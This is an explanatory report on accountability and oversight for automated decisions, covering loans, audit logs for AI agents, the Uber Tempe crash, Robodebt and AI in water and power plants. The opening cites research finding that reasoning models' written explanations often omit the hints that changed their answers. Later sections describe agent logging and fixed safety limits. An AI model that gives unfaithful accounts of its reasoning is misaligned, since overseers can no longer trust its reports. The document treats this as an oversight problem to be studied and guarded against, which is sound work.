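The reason a system gives may not be what produced its output. This is a particular problem with language models, which can write a plausible explanation for almost anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but a bank would need good evidence that a newer model's reasoning was more reliable before copying it into a refusal letter.

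Changing the inputs and seeing what happens is safer, provided the bank or agency has kept the model version. This is also close to what the court suggested in the Austrian case. But several changes might each have got Elena her loan. Her estimate might fall to 7.9 per cent if she borrowed €9,000, to 7.8 per cent if she had lived longer at her address, and to 6.8 per cent without the car loan. All three statements are true, but only the last would lead her to the mistake. If the bank advised her to borrow less, its explanation would be accurate but the error would remain.

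Logs can also be so large that a reviewer needs a specific question and a way to search them. A bank that handles 3,000 applications a day and stores 200 items for each adds 600,000 items a day. Yet some problems appear only across many cases. If the agency failed to update its files for everyone who had repaid that car lender, Elena's file alone wouldn't show it. Kroll and colleagues add that people who check the decisions made about them won't expose favouritism, since someone who received a loan against the rules has no reason to complain.

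Comparing cases requires reviewers to open other people's financial records. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed logs could harm vulnerable people if they leaked, and that police or surveillance agencies might want them. They advise organisations to restrict access and record who opens the files. There can also be good reasons to keep the scoring rule secret. If applicants knew that a long stay at one address raised their score, some might keep giving an old address after moving, which would make the score less useful.

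### Someone who can change the result

The GDPR right to human intervention is of little use to Elena if the person who intervenes can't reverse the refusal. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's human rights committee said that this person must be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view. Crick, who advises a British government department on science but wrote in a personal capacity, wants organisations to build notice, reasons, challenge and redress into the systems they design.

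In the loan case, a complaints officer who can only rerun the application will get 9.1 per cent again. The officer needs authority to accept the car lender's receipt, have the agency correct its file, and approve the loan if the new score allows it. Speed also matters, because if Elena wanted the money to repair her van and the correction takes four months, she may lose her work before the bank reverses its decision.

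### An agent that takes 300 steps

Now suppose the bank gives the job to an AI agent. The agent collects Elena's documents, queries the credit agency, starts a second agent to estimate her spending from her bank statements, and drafts the letter, all in 300 steps. At step 41, the second agent mistakes a monthly transfer to Elena's own savings account for a loan repayment. Every later step follows sensibly from that mistake, so a reviewer who reads only the final calculation will find nothing wrong.

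Bengio and colleagues address this with three of their principles for agents. Under traceable identity, each agent has a unique identifier and credentials that expire, cover only certain tasks and can't be passed to another agent. If the bank lets its agents use an employee's login, the log will list all 300 steps under the employee's name. The second agent may exist for only a few seconds, so it needs a temporary identity of its own and a record of who authorised it.

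Auditability requires a log of the agent's inputs, the tools it used, the settings it chose and the results. Bengio and colleagues also want developers to record rejected plans and how retrieved information affected the agent's decisions. The log should reveal tampering, for example by including in each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that deleting one causes a mismatch in the next. This method can't detect actions that the system never logged.

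An agent is harder to rerun than a scoring model because language models usually generate text partly at random, and the websites and databases the agent uses may change by the next day. Recording the random seed can in principle deal with the randomness, but the bank would also need copies of whatever the agent read. Kroll and colleagues called saving a program's whole environment "unwieldy" in 2017, when programs typically used far less outside data.

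When several organisations' agents work together, Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for keeping the audit trail coherent to whoever runs the coordinating software. This works if, for example, a bank coordinates all the agents. But if the bank's agent negotiates directly with a credit agency's agent, each organisation may hold half the trail and regard its half as confidential.

Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal to make the record easier to understand by bundling a summary of the agent's plan with each tool's inputs and results and a note on whether the agent complied with policy. A reviewer could start from the summary, notice a high spending estimate, and open the bank statement it was based on. The reviewer should trust the tool records more than the summary, because a model's account of its plan may be as unreliable as its account of its reasons.

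Some important steps should be shown to people right away rather than left for a reviewer to find later. A group of major Chinese developers has committed to alerting users to critical operations as they happen and showing them the full sequence of actions. A bank could do something similar for applicants. If it showed Elena the list of debts the agent had found before deciding, she could point out the savings account and the car loan herself.

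## Who is accountable when an automated decision causes harm?

Good records might show that the bank's agent mistook Elena's savings for a loan repayment, but they wouldn't settle who owes her an explanation or who should pay for the work she lost. The bank, the credit agency, the software company and the employee who confirmed the refusal could each blame one of the others.

### What an account involves

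Bovens holds in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that an actor is accountable only if a forum can question it and it could face consequences, even if none follow. By this definition, a company that publishes a yearly report on its AI systems isn't accountable if nobody can question the company.

A public body may answer to several forums, including parliament, courts, auditors, professional associations and the people it serves. These forums apply different standards, so a court might accept a scheme that an auditor considers wasteful. Some also depend on others to impose consequences. An ombudsman usually can't punish an agency, but can expose its conduct so that parliament puts pressure on the minister.

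Working out who should answer is often harder, because many people contribute to what an organisation does. Bovens describes four approaches. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its most senior official, any member for what the whole organisation did, or each person for their own part. Bovens thinks the last is usually the fairest, but it requires outsiders to find out who did what. Courts often hold the organisation to account so that they don't have to find this out.

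### Nissenbaum's barriers

In 1996, Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how machine learning has changed each one.

One barrier to accountability is the number of people involved. No single person in a software company makes every decision, and separate teams write separate parts. Programs also depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault. Developers now build on models that other companies have trained, and those models also have many makers.

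Another barrier to accountability is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because some errors are unavoidable. If a system for detecting skin cancer is 94 per cent accurate in tests, its developer can describe any missed cancer as one of the expected 6 per cent. But that expected error rate doesn't excuse a fall in accuracy to 85 per cent after a hospital starts using the system on different patients.

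People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth barrier to accountability, ownership without liability, depends especially on terms that customers accept without reading.

Accountability is still possible. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a chain of models as a solvable technical problem, and new testing tools can show that a bug once called "inevitable" was the result of carelessness. But confusion about who is responsible seems to reach the workplace. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain whose employers used AI. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to trust blindly that other companies were complying with the rules. The team recruited them through its own contacts, so these numbers are only a rough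 guide.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible. He considers it unjust to hold people responsible for what they couldn't control. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual how it will behave. An operator who follows the manual therefore has control and takes responsibility, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes. A machine that keeps learning during use can change its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

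Matthias imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines, so he thinks it must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

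The most natural reply is that somebody chose to install the lift. The owner could foresee that a lift which learns by trial and error would sometimes make people wait, even without foreseeing this particular delay. Moral philosophers reason the same way about a drunk driver, who may have little control at the moment of the crash but is responsible for deciding to drink and drive. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such lifts without adequate warnings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) adds that unpredictability gives developers a reason to think harder about what could go wrong.

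The same chapter distinguishes a true responsibility gap from a case where responsibility is hard to divide. Nearly 200 people died in 1987 when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge. A crew member had left the doors open, another had failed to check them, and the ship had design faults. Investigators could argue about how much each person was to blame, but it would have been absurd to conclude that nobody was to blame.

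Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates too many responsible people. On his view, someone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck isn't to blame but still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to drive off and call it a misfortune. When a self-driving lorry hits someone, its engineers, testers and users may all owe an explanation.

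This argument is persuasive about explanations, but it is less useful in practice. A family could receive 40 sincere explanations and no compensation, and perhaps none of the 40 people would have the power to change the lorry. Kiener accepts that dealing with so many answerable people is difficult.

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people should sometimes welcome a gap in responsibility. Some choices, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, are terrible whatever one decides, and letting a machine choose could spare a doctor the guilt. But the same arrangement might also let a hospital that bought too few ventilators escape blame.

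The reply to Matthias works when the deployer could foresee the general kind of harm, which probably covers most cases. It is weaker when a system harms people in a way that no careful person would have expected. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) explain that this matters even to people who have no interest in blame, because if designers, regulators and users can all reliably excuse themselves, they have less reason to prevent the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also note that large bureaucracies produced such excuses long before machine learning.

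### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to give engineers requirements they can design for, so that an organisation can avoid an accountability gap in advance. Like the campaigners at Article 36, they deny that having a human in the loop is enough. They set two conditions, and a system must meet both.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, even when the facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well by relying on the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The dosing system at the waterworks has a similar weakness, because it follows the sensor's reading even when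 the sensor is dirty.

The reasons can be those of someone other than the operator. A car designed not to exceed the speed limit may frustrate its driver and still follow the reasons of the legislators who set the limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and that a system under meaningful control can serve bad ends.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. An engineer who understands the software but considers accidents someone else's responsibility doesn't meet the condition, and neither does a manager who accepts the blame for a system they don't understand.

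A system could pass both of these tests for meaningful control while acting for months without anyone approving its actions, and it could fail both even if a person had to approve every output.

### Blaming whoever was nearest

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

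One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signaled a valve to close, even if the valve had not closed. The valve was stuck open, and operators who relied on the light misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. Investigators found serious problems with design and training, but operator error became a large part of the public story.

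Elish worked from a few detailed cases, so her research shows how blame can shift but doesn't measure how often. According to an essay on AIhub, operators also quietly correct a system's mistakes before an accident happens, and the system gets credit for being reliable.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

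The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it didn't recognise that she was crossing in front of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

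With 1.2 seconds left, the system calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before an emergency manoeuvre, to stop the car from braking for false alarms. The system sounded a warning and began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before the impact. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's setup disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving.

Vasquez had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two to one some months earlier. Its managers could check video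 of operators at work but rarely did.

Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests.

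The case fits Elish's account only in part. Vasquez had a working brake and a clear duty to watch the road, so she had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. But Uber relied on one person to stay alert for hours at night, despite the limits on attention that Bainbridge had described. Vasquez could have saved Herzberg that evening, but she was the only one to get a criminal record, even though Uber could have made every car in the fleet safer. The car also failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. Everyone involved had a strong reason not to hit a person in the road, but the system responded properly to that reason only if the person was near a crossing.

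### Robodebt

In Australia, an entire government department failed over several years, using software that did little more than average people's incomes. The scheme, known as Robodebt, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the earnings they had reported, even though entitlement depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight.

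Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record would show A$26,000. The software would average this over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The department then asked people like her to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, it could use the average to calculate a debt. Before the scheme, staff had more often checked such cases and asked employers for records themselves.

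In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging in this way was inconsistent with social security law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 didn't mention this. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher and more public body, but the department didn't appeal and carried on averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem had little chance of learning about them.

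The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. When that court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had misled the cabinet about the need to change the law, and had misled the ombudsman who examined the scheme in 2017. She also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to the cabinet and later became prime minister, had not asked an obvious question about the legal advice and had so allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

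The cabinet, the tribunal and the ombudsman were all forums that could ask questions, but the cabinet and the ombudsman got misleading answers, and the tribunal could decide only the case in front of it. The method was simple and several officials knew what was wrong with it, so this was not the responsibility gap Matthias described. Consequences for individuals came late. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times in total, but it could recommend penalties only for those still in the public service.

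### Product liability and fault

Someone harmed by an automated decision often has to prove in court that someone else was careless. This is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's software. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the output that caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that a developer or deployer was careless therefore still depend mostly on each country's law.

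The EU has gone further with defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. A manufacturer also can't use contract terms to escape liability to an injured person, which removes part of Nissenbaum's fourth barrier.

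Under the directive, courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and its preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm it causes. The manufacturer of Matthias's learning lift would therefore gain little by arguing that nobody could have predicted what it did.

But the missed meeting wouldn't qualify, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. If faulty dosing software made people ill, they could sue its developer. Elena would have no claim under the directive for a refused loan, nor would most victims of a scheme like Robodebt. The directive also deals mainly with those who make and sell products, so claims against a careless deployer fall largely under national law.

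### The financial regulators' answer

Banks make too many automated decisions for a person to approve each one. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop. In June, the FSB began consulting on 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

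British rules already make named senior managers responsible for parts of a financial firm. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for not having taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Because the firm has to decide beforehand who is responsible for each area, regulators don't have to work out which of the many people behind a model to hold accountable.

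What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when the firm bought its model from someone else. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of Britain's financial regulators, gave examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that these examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. In *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), he argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

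The regulators' view makes good sense for loans, since a bank can reopen a refusal and compensate the customer. It would be a poor reason to remove the operator from a waterworks, because holding an executive accountable later can't undo a harmful dose of chemicals in the water.

### Developer, deployer or operator?

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose the developer of the dosing system could add a check for failing sensors for €400,000. If it doesn't, its 200 customers would each have to spend €10,000 on their own check, for a total of €2 million. Making the developer pay for accidents that the check would have prevented encourages the cheaper solution. But only the utility can clean its sensors. A developer that had to pay for every accident would be paying for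 its customers' neglect, and would probably raise its prices or stop selling to small utilities.

| Who answers | What this encourages | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fixing a fault once for all customers; disclosing the system's limits | Customers take less care; the developer avoids useful but risky markets |
| Deployer | Testing before purchase, maintenance, adequate staffing | It may be unable to inspect the model or to afford compensation |
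| Operator | Paying attention and following procedure | Staff hide mistakes or choose whatever is easiest to defend; the company saves money on safety |

Operators are usually the worst choice to bear most of the cost. They can't redesign the software, hire a second person or pay a town's medical bills. Fear of punishment may also discourage them from reporting near misses that would help the utility prevent an accident. Operators should still answer for what they do control, as Vasquez did for looking at her phone, but holding only them accountable leaves the staffing and software unchanged.

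Whether the developer or the deployer is accountable depends on what went wrong. The experts in the Delphi study mostly gave developers a large share of responsibility for AI risks, which makes sense when a model fails in the same way everywhere. That reasoning doesn't fit Robodebt, because the government designed the method and ignored its own lawyers.

The people harmed shouldn't have to settle that argument before anyone will respond to them. A household with contaminated water knows which utility supplies it, but has probably never heard of the company that wrote the dosing software. The law could make the utility compensate the household first and let it recover the money from the developer if the software was faulty. The utility would then have good reason to ask for test results before signing the contract, and to refuse terms that left it to pay for the developer's mistakes.

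## How far can critical infrastructure rely on automated outputs?

Accountability mostly works after the harm, so a utility also has to decide in advance how much an automated output may do by itself.

Deciding how far to rely on automated outputs is harder for infrastructure than for loans, partly because the harm is physical. In *Load-Bearing*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that an AI failure at a bank may give a customer a pointless fraud warning, while one at a utility may leave people without power or water.

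Failures also spread between services. A waterworks needs electricity for its pumps, the power company needs data networks to run the grid, and those networks need electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, identify electricity and communications as the sectors where small faults often become large ones. Essential services such as water also have to continue while people work out what went wrong, whereas a bank that distrusts its scoring model can stop lending for a few days.

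### What AI does at each level of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant using the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the model to show where infrastructure operators already use AI or might use it. The last column applies their scheme to the waterworks.

| Level | Equipment | What AI does there | At the waterworks |
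|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | Learns from the data they produce | The chlorine sensor and dosing pump |
| 1 | Small computers that control one process | Spots anomalies, balances loads or holds a known safe state, using small pre-trained models | The controller that keeps the dose on target |
| 2 | Operators' screens and software for one process | Detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators | A warning that the pump is vibrating oddly |
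| 3 | Records and supervision for the whole site | Predicts maintenance needs and recommends operating decisions | A forecast of when the sensor will need cleaning |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Analyses exported data, improves workflows and looks for cyberattacks, sometimes with language models or agents | An agent that plans shifts and orders chemicals |

An error at the lower levels has physical effects sooner. A wrong figure in a controller affects the pump directly, while one in an office spreadsheet has no effect until somebody acts on it. But the levels don't separate risks completely. An office agent can cause the bad dose without touching the pump, by changing sensor cleaning from weekly to monthly.

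Operators already use AI at several levels. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists dashboards that add analysis to control-room software, real-time management of loads and, more recently, groups of agents that support decisions. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor its effects on their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but Pendleton and colleagues also think adoption is outpacing safeguards. The most useful figure would be the number of plants that let AI change a physical setting without approval, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count.

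### What the security agencies advise

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. They want operators to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need. NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, summarised the test in its announcement as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

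Those benefits can be substantial. The agencies describe a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It will count the project a success if downtime falls by 25 per cent and maintenance costs fall by 15 per cent. It also requires that false alarms be rare and that alerts give operators enough context to act.

The guidance is strictest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies reason that such models can invent plausible but false information, and that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the advice doesn't rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance records.

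Language models have improved since the agencies wrote this, but improvement alone doesn't make them fit for a safety function. International standards grade such functions by how often they fail when needed, and one of the stricter grades allows fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. To be 95 per cent confident that a system meets that grade, an engineer would need to run about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so a model that passes a test once may respond differently the next time.

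How people should intervene depends on what the AI can do. If it only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting these through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They are more cautious about AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. For this kind of AI, they want certain conditions to trigger human intervention, such as a crossed safety threshold, a conflicting reading from another sensor, or a change in the plant's state.

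The waterworks might let its AI adjust the chlorine dose between 1.3 and 1.7 milligrams per litre without an operator's approval. The AI would need approval to go higher, to act when two chlorine meters gave different readings, or to continue after the works switched from river water to a reservoir. The mistaken dose of 2.4 would have needed approval because it was above 1.7, and probably also because the meters' readings differed.

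The agencies also advise operators to:

- set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the quality of outputs falls too low
- log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines
- send data out of the plant to the AI where possible, so that the AI has no permanent connection back in
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails, without interrupting critical operations

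The agencies state that the guidance imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal duties. Operators set their own thresholds, which is reasonable because a safe threshold for a gas turbine can't be applied to chlorine. But a utility could set very loose thresholds and still claim to follow the guidance. Unlike the drafters of most AI declarations, the agencies consulted companies that run physical plants, including BP and some Australian infrastructure organisations.

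### Actions that can't wait for approval

On a power grid, requiring a person to approve every action would be dangerous. When a transmission line short-circuits, a protective relay typically has to detect the fault and have the line disconnected within about a tenth of a second. An operator could not read the alert and respond before the equipment burned out. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise argue that people are physically too slow to balance loads within milliseconds or to stop some electrical failures from cascading.

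The need for speed justifies automation, but not necessarily AI. Relays have protected power grids for decades by following fixed rules. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that AI may be too slow for some plants, and give delay as one reason to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. For the fastest actions, a fixed rule or a small, well-tested model on site is a much better candidate than a language model in a distant data centre.

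Sharma and Pursiainen sort infrastructure tasks into four oversight modes based on factors such as how quickly someone must act and how much harm an error could cause.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested uses |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Set safety constraints and fallbacks beforehand; take no part in routine operation | Millisecond load balancing; stopping cascading electrical failures |
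| On the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance; steady operation |
| In the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service; reconfiguring a network |
| In command | Set goals, limits and the points at which people must take over | Large failures, cyberwarfare and disaster recovery |

One plant may use several modes at once, or switch between them as conditions change. Distinguishing these modes is more useful than asking whether a whole plant should keep people in the loop. But Sharma and Pursiainen base the scheme on earlier literature and standards and don't test it in a plant.

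Switching between modes may be the hardest part, as Bainbridge's argument about taking over suggests. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress and too much information impair human judgement in a crisis, and they recommend heavy investment in simulations and exercises. Some actions also fit two modes. For example, the consequences of cutting off part of a city to save the rest of the grid are serious enough to suggest human approval, but the cut may have to happen within seconds. People can realistically approve such an action only in advance, by agreeing on a rule.

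### Fixed limits around a changing model

Advance approval often takes the form of limits that the AI can't change. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on using non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment.

At the waterworks, for example, the AI might output a dose of 2.4 milligrams per litre, up from 1.5. A simple program that allows only doses between 0.8 and 2.0, and no increase of more than 0.2 at a time, would send 1.7 to the pump and alert the operator. If the AI's output stayed at 2.4, the dose would rise to 1.9 and then stop at 2.0. The limit on each step would give the operator a few more minutes to respond, and the upper limit would keep the mistake fairly small.

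A separate safety system measures chlorine further downstream with its own meter. If the level passes 4 milligrams per litre, this system takes over the pump from the AI. It must not share the AI's sensor or computer.

Engineers can test a program with three numbers far more thoroughly than a model that has learned from millions of readings. The utility can also replace the model without proving the safety system again from scratch, as long as the two really are separate. This gives the AI some freedom to improve the process without anyone having to trust it completely.

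Narrow limits leave the AI little to improve. If the model is usually right and keeps reaching the upper limit, managers will be tempted to raise it. They may have good reason to, but the model's ordinary record isn't enough, because the limit exists for the times when the model is wrong. Limits also don't protect against a bad output inside the permitted range, or against a danger that nobody thought to measure.

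### When most alarms are false

Utilities often use AI to warn people rather than to control equipment. This is safer, but only if people can use the warnings. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise operators to compare how often a system raises false alarms with how often real faults occur.

Suppose that an AI system checks a pump once a minute, and that one reading in 1,000 comes from a real fault. The system detects 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of normal readings. That sounds accurate, but this is what happens over 100,000 readings:

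| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or about 4.5 per cent. The operator gets around 30 alarms a day from this one pump, and one or two of them are real. Normal readings are so much more common than faults that most alarms are false even when the error rate on normal readings is small.

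Even if the system caught every fault, the share of real alarms would rise only to 4.8 per cent. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 2 per cent of normal readings to about 0.1 per cent.

The utility could instead sound the alarm only when a second, equally accurate system agrees. If the two systems make their mistakes independently, about 90 real alarms and 40 false ones remain, so 69 per cent of alarms are real. But the number of missed faults roughly doubles, from five to ten, and sharing a sensor between the systems would remove most of the benefit.

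The same table shows why operators come to trust silence. When there is no alarm, the chance of a fault is about one in 20,000, so it is reasonable for an operator to relax, provided the alarm system is working.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working and the company's operators didn't know. The system was conventional software, not AI, but the operators depended on it much as they might depend on an AI monitor today.

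The alarm program stalled shortly after 2.14 in the afternoon while processing an event. At 2.41 the main computer running it failed, and the software moved automatically to a backup. Because the stalled program moved too, the backup failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main computer and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarms still weren't working, but the staff didn't check with the control room.

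Some paper charts in the control room kept scrolling but drew flat lines, and no one appears to have noticed. At 2.32 a neighbouring power company called about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm and dismissed the report. Operators took more than 90 minutes to begin suspecting the alarm system, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the official report by NERC, the North American grid reliability body.

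The control system was still collecting accurate readings, so the operators had access to most of the information they needed. They could have checked the grid screen by screen if they had known the alarms were dead, but nobody had set the system up to alert them when the alarms failed. An analyst at the regional body responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy had also switched off the automatic run of an important monitoring tool to fix a fault, then gone to lunch without remembering to switch it back on.

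Meanwhile, three major lines failed between 3.05 and 3.41 after touching trees that had grown into the space below the wires. The lines were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of the load that FirstEnergy allowed. Staying within fixed operating limits didn't protect them because those limits concerned only electrical load.

By about 3.46, the only way to prevent the blackout might have been to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, roughly an eighth of FirstEnergy's load. Nobody did, and it may already have been too late. Staff discussed a full restart of the control system but decided against it because the grid was already in trouble and they would have had even less information during the restart.

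Another major line failed at 4.06, and the collapse spread too fast for anyone to stop. Lines and generators disconnected automatically to avoid damage, which saved a great deal of equipment but helped spread the blackout by putting more strain on those still running. The blackout reached eight states and Ontario and cost $6 billion or more by some estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

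A modern AI system might have done better than the operators by detecting the flat charts and connecting them with the calls from outside. But it would have had to run separately from the computers that failed, and the operators would have needed a reason to believe it. A simpler remedy is to send a test alarm every few minutes and have a separate device sound a warning if the test doesn't arrive.

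### Running the plant without the AI

CISA and ASD's ACSC want AI-enabled processes to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. These fallbacks require very different staffing. With traditional automation, a waterworks might add a fixed amount of chlorine per litre of flow, which works with one person on the night shift. Manual control needs enough people who remember how to dose. If the utility has replaced four night operators with one who watches three sites, that person can't dose by hand at all three, however skilled they are.

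Skills can fade too, as the Polish bowel examinations suggested. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. An operator who smells too much chlorine in the water isn't relying on the dirty sensor.

The utility also needs to decide when to fall back to the fixed rule. It could do so if two chlorine meters differ by more than 0.3 milligrams per litre for ten minutes, or if the AI's data stop arriving. The conditions for turning the AI back on should be stricter, perhaps six hours of agreement between the meters and a manager's approval. Otherwise the plant may switch back and forth while the operator tries to find the fault. The utility should practise falling back, first on a quiet weekday with everyone present and later at night.

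Using AI to run equipment closer to its physical limits makes it harder to go back to operating without the AI. Suppose a power company relies on AI forecasts to carry 10 per cent more electricity on its lines than its old rules allow. If the AI fails on a hot afternoon, the company has to find that 10 per cent elsewhere or cut customers off to return to the old rules. The old rules are a workable fallback only if the company also keeps enough spare capacity to operate under them.

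### AI agents in the control room

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published further guidance, which NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand agency, announced as *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The guidance covers AI agents in ordinary computer networks and refers readers to the December guidance for operational technology.

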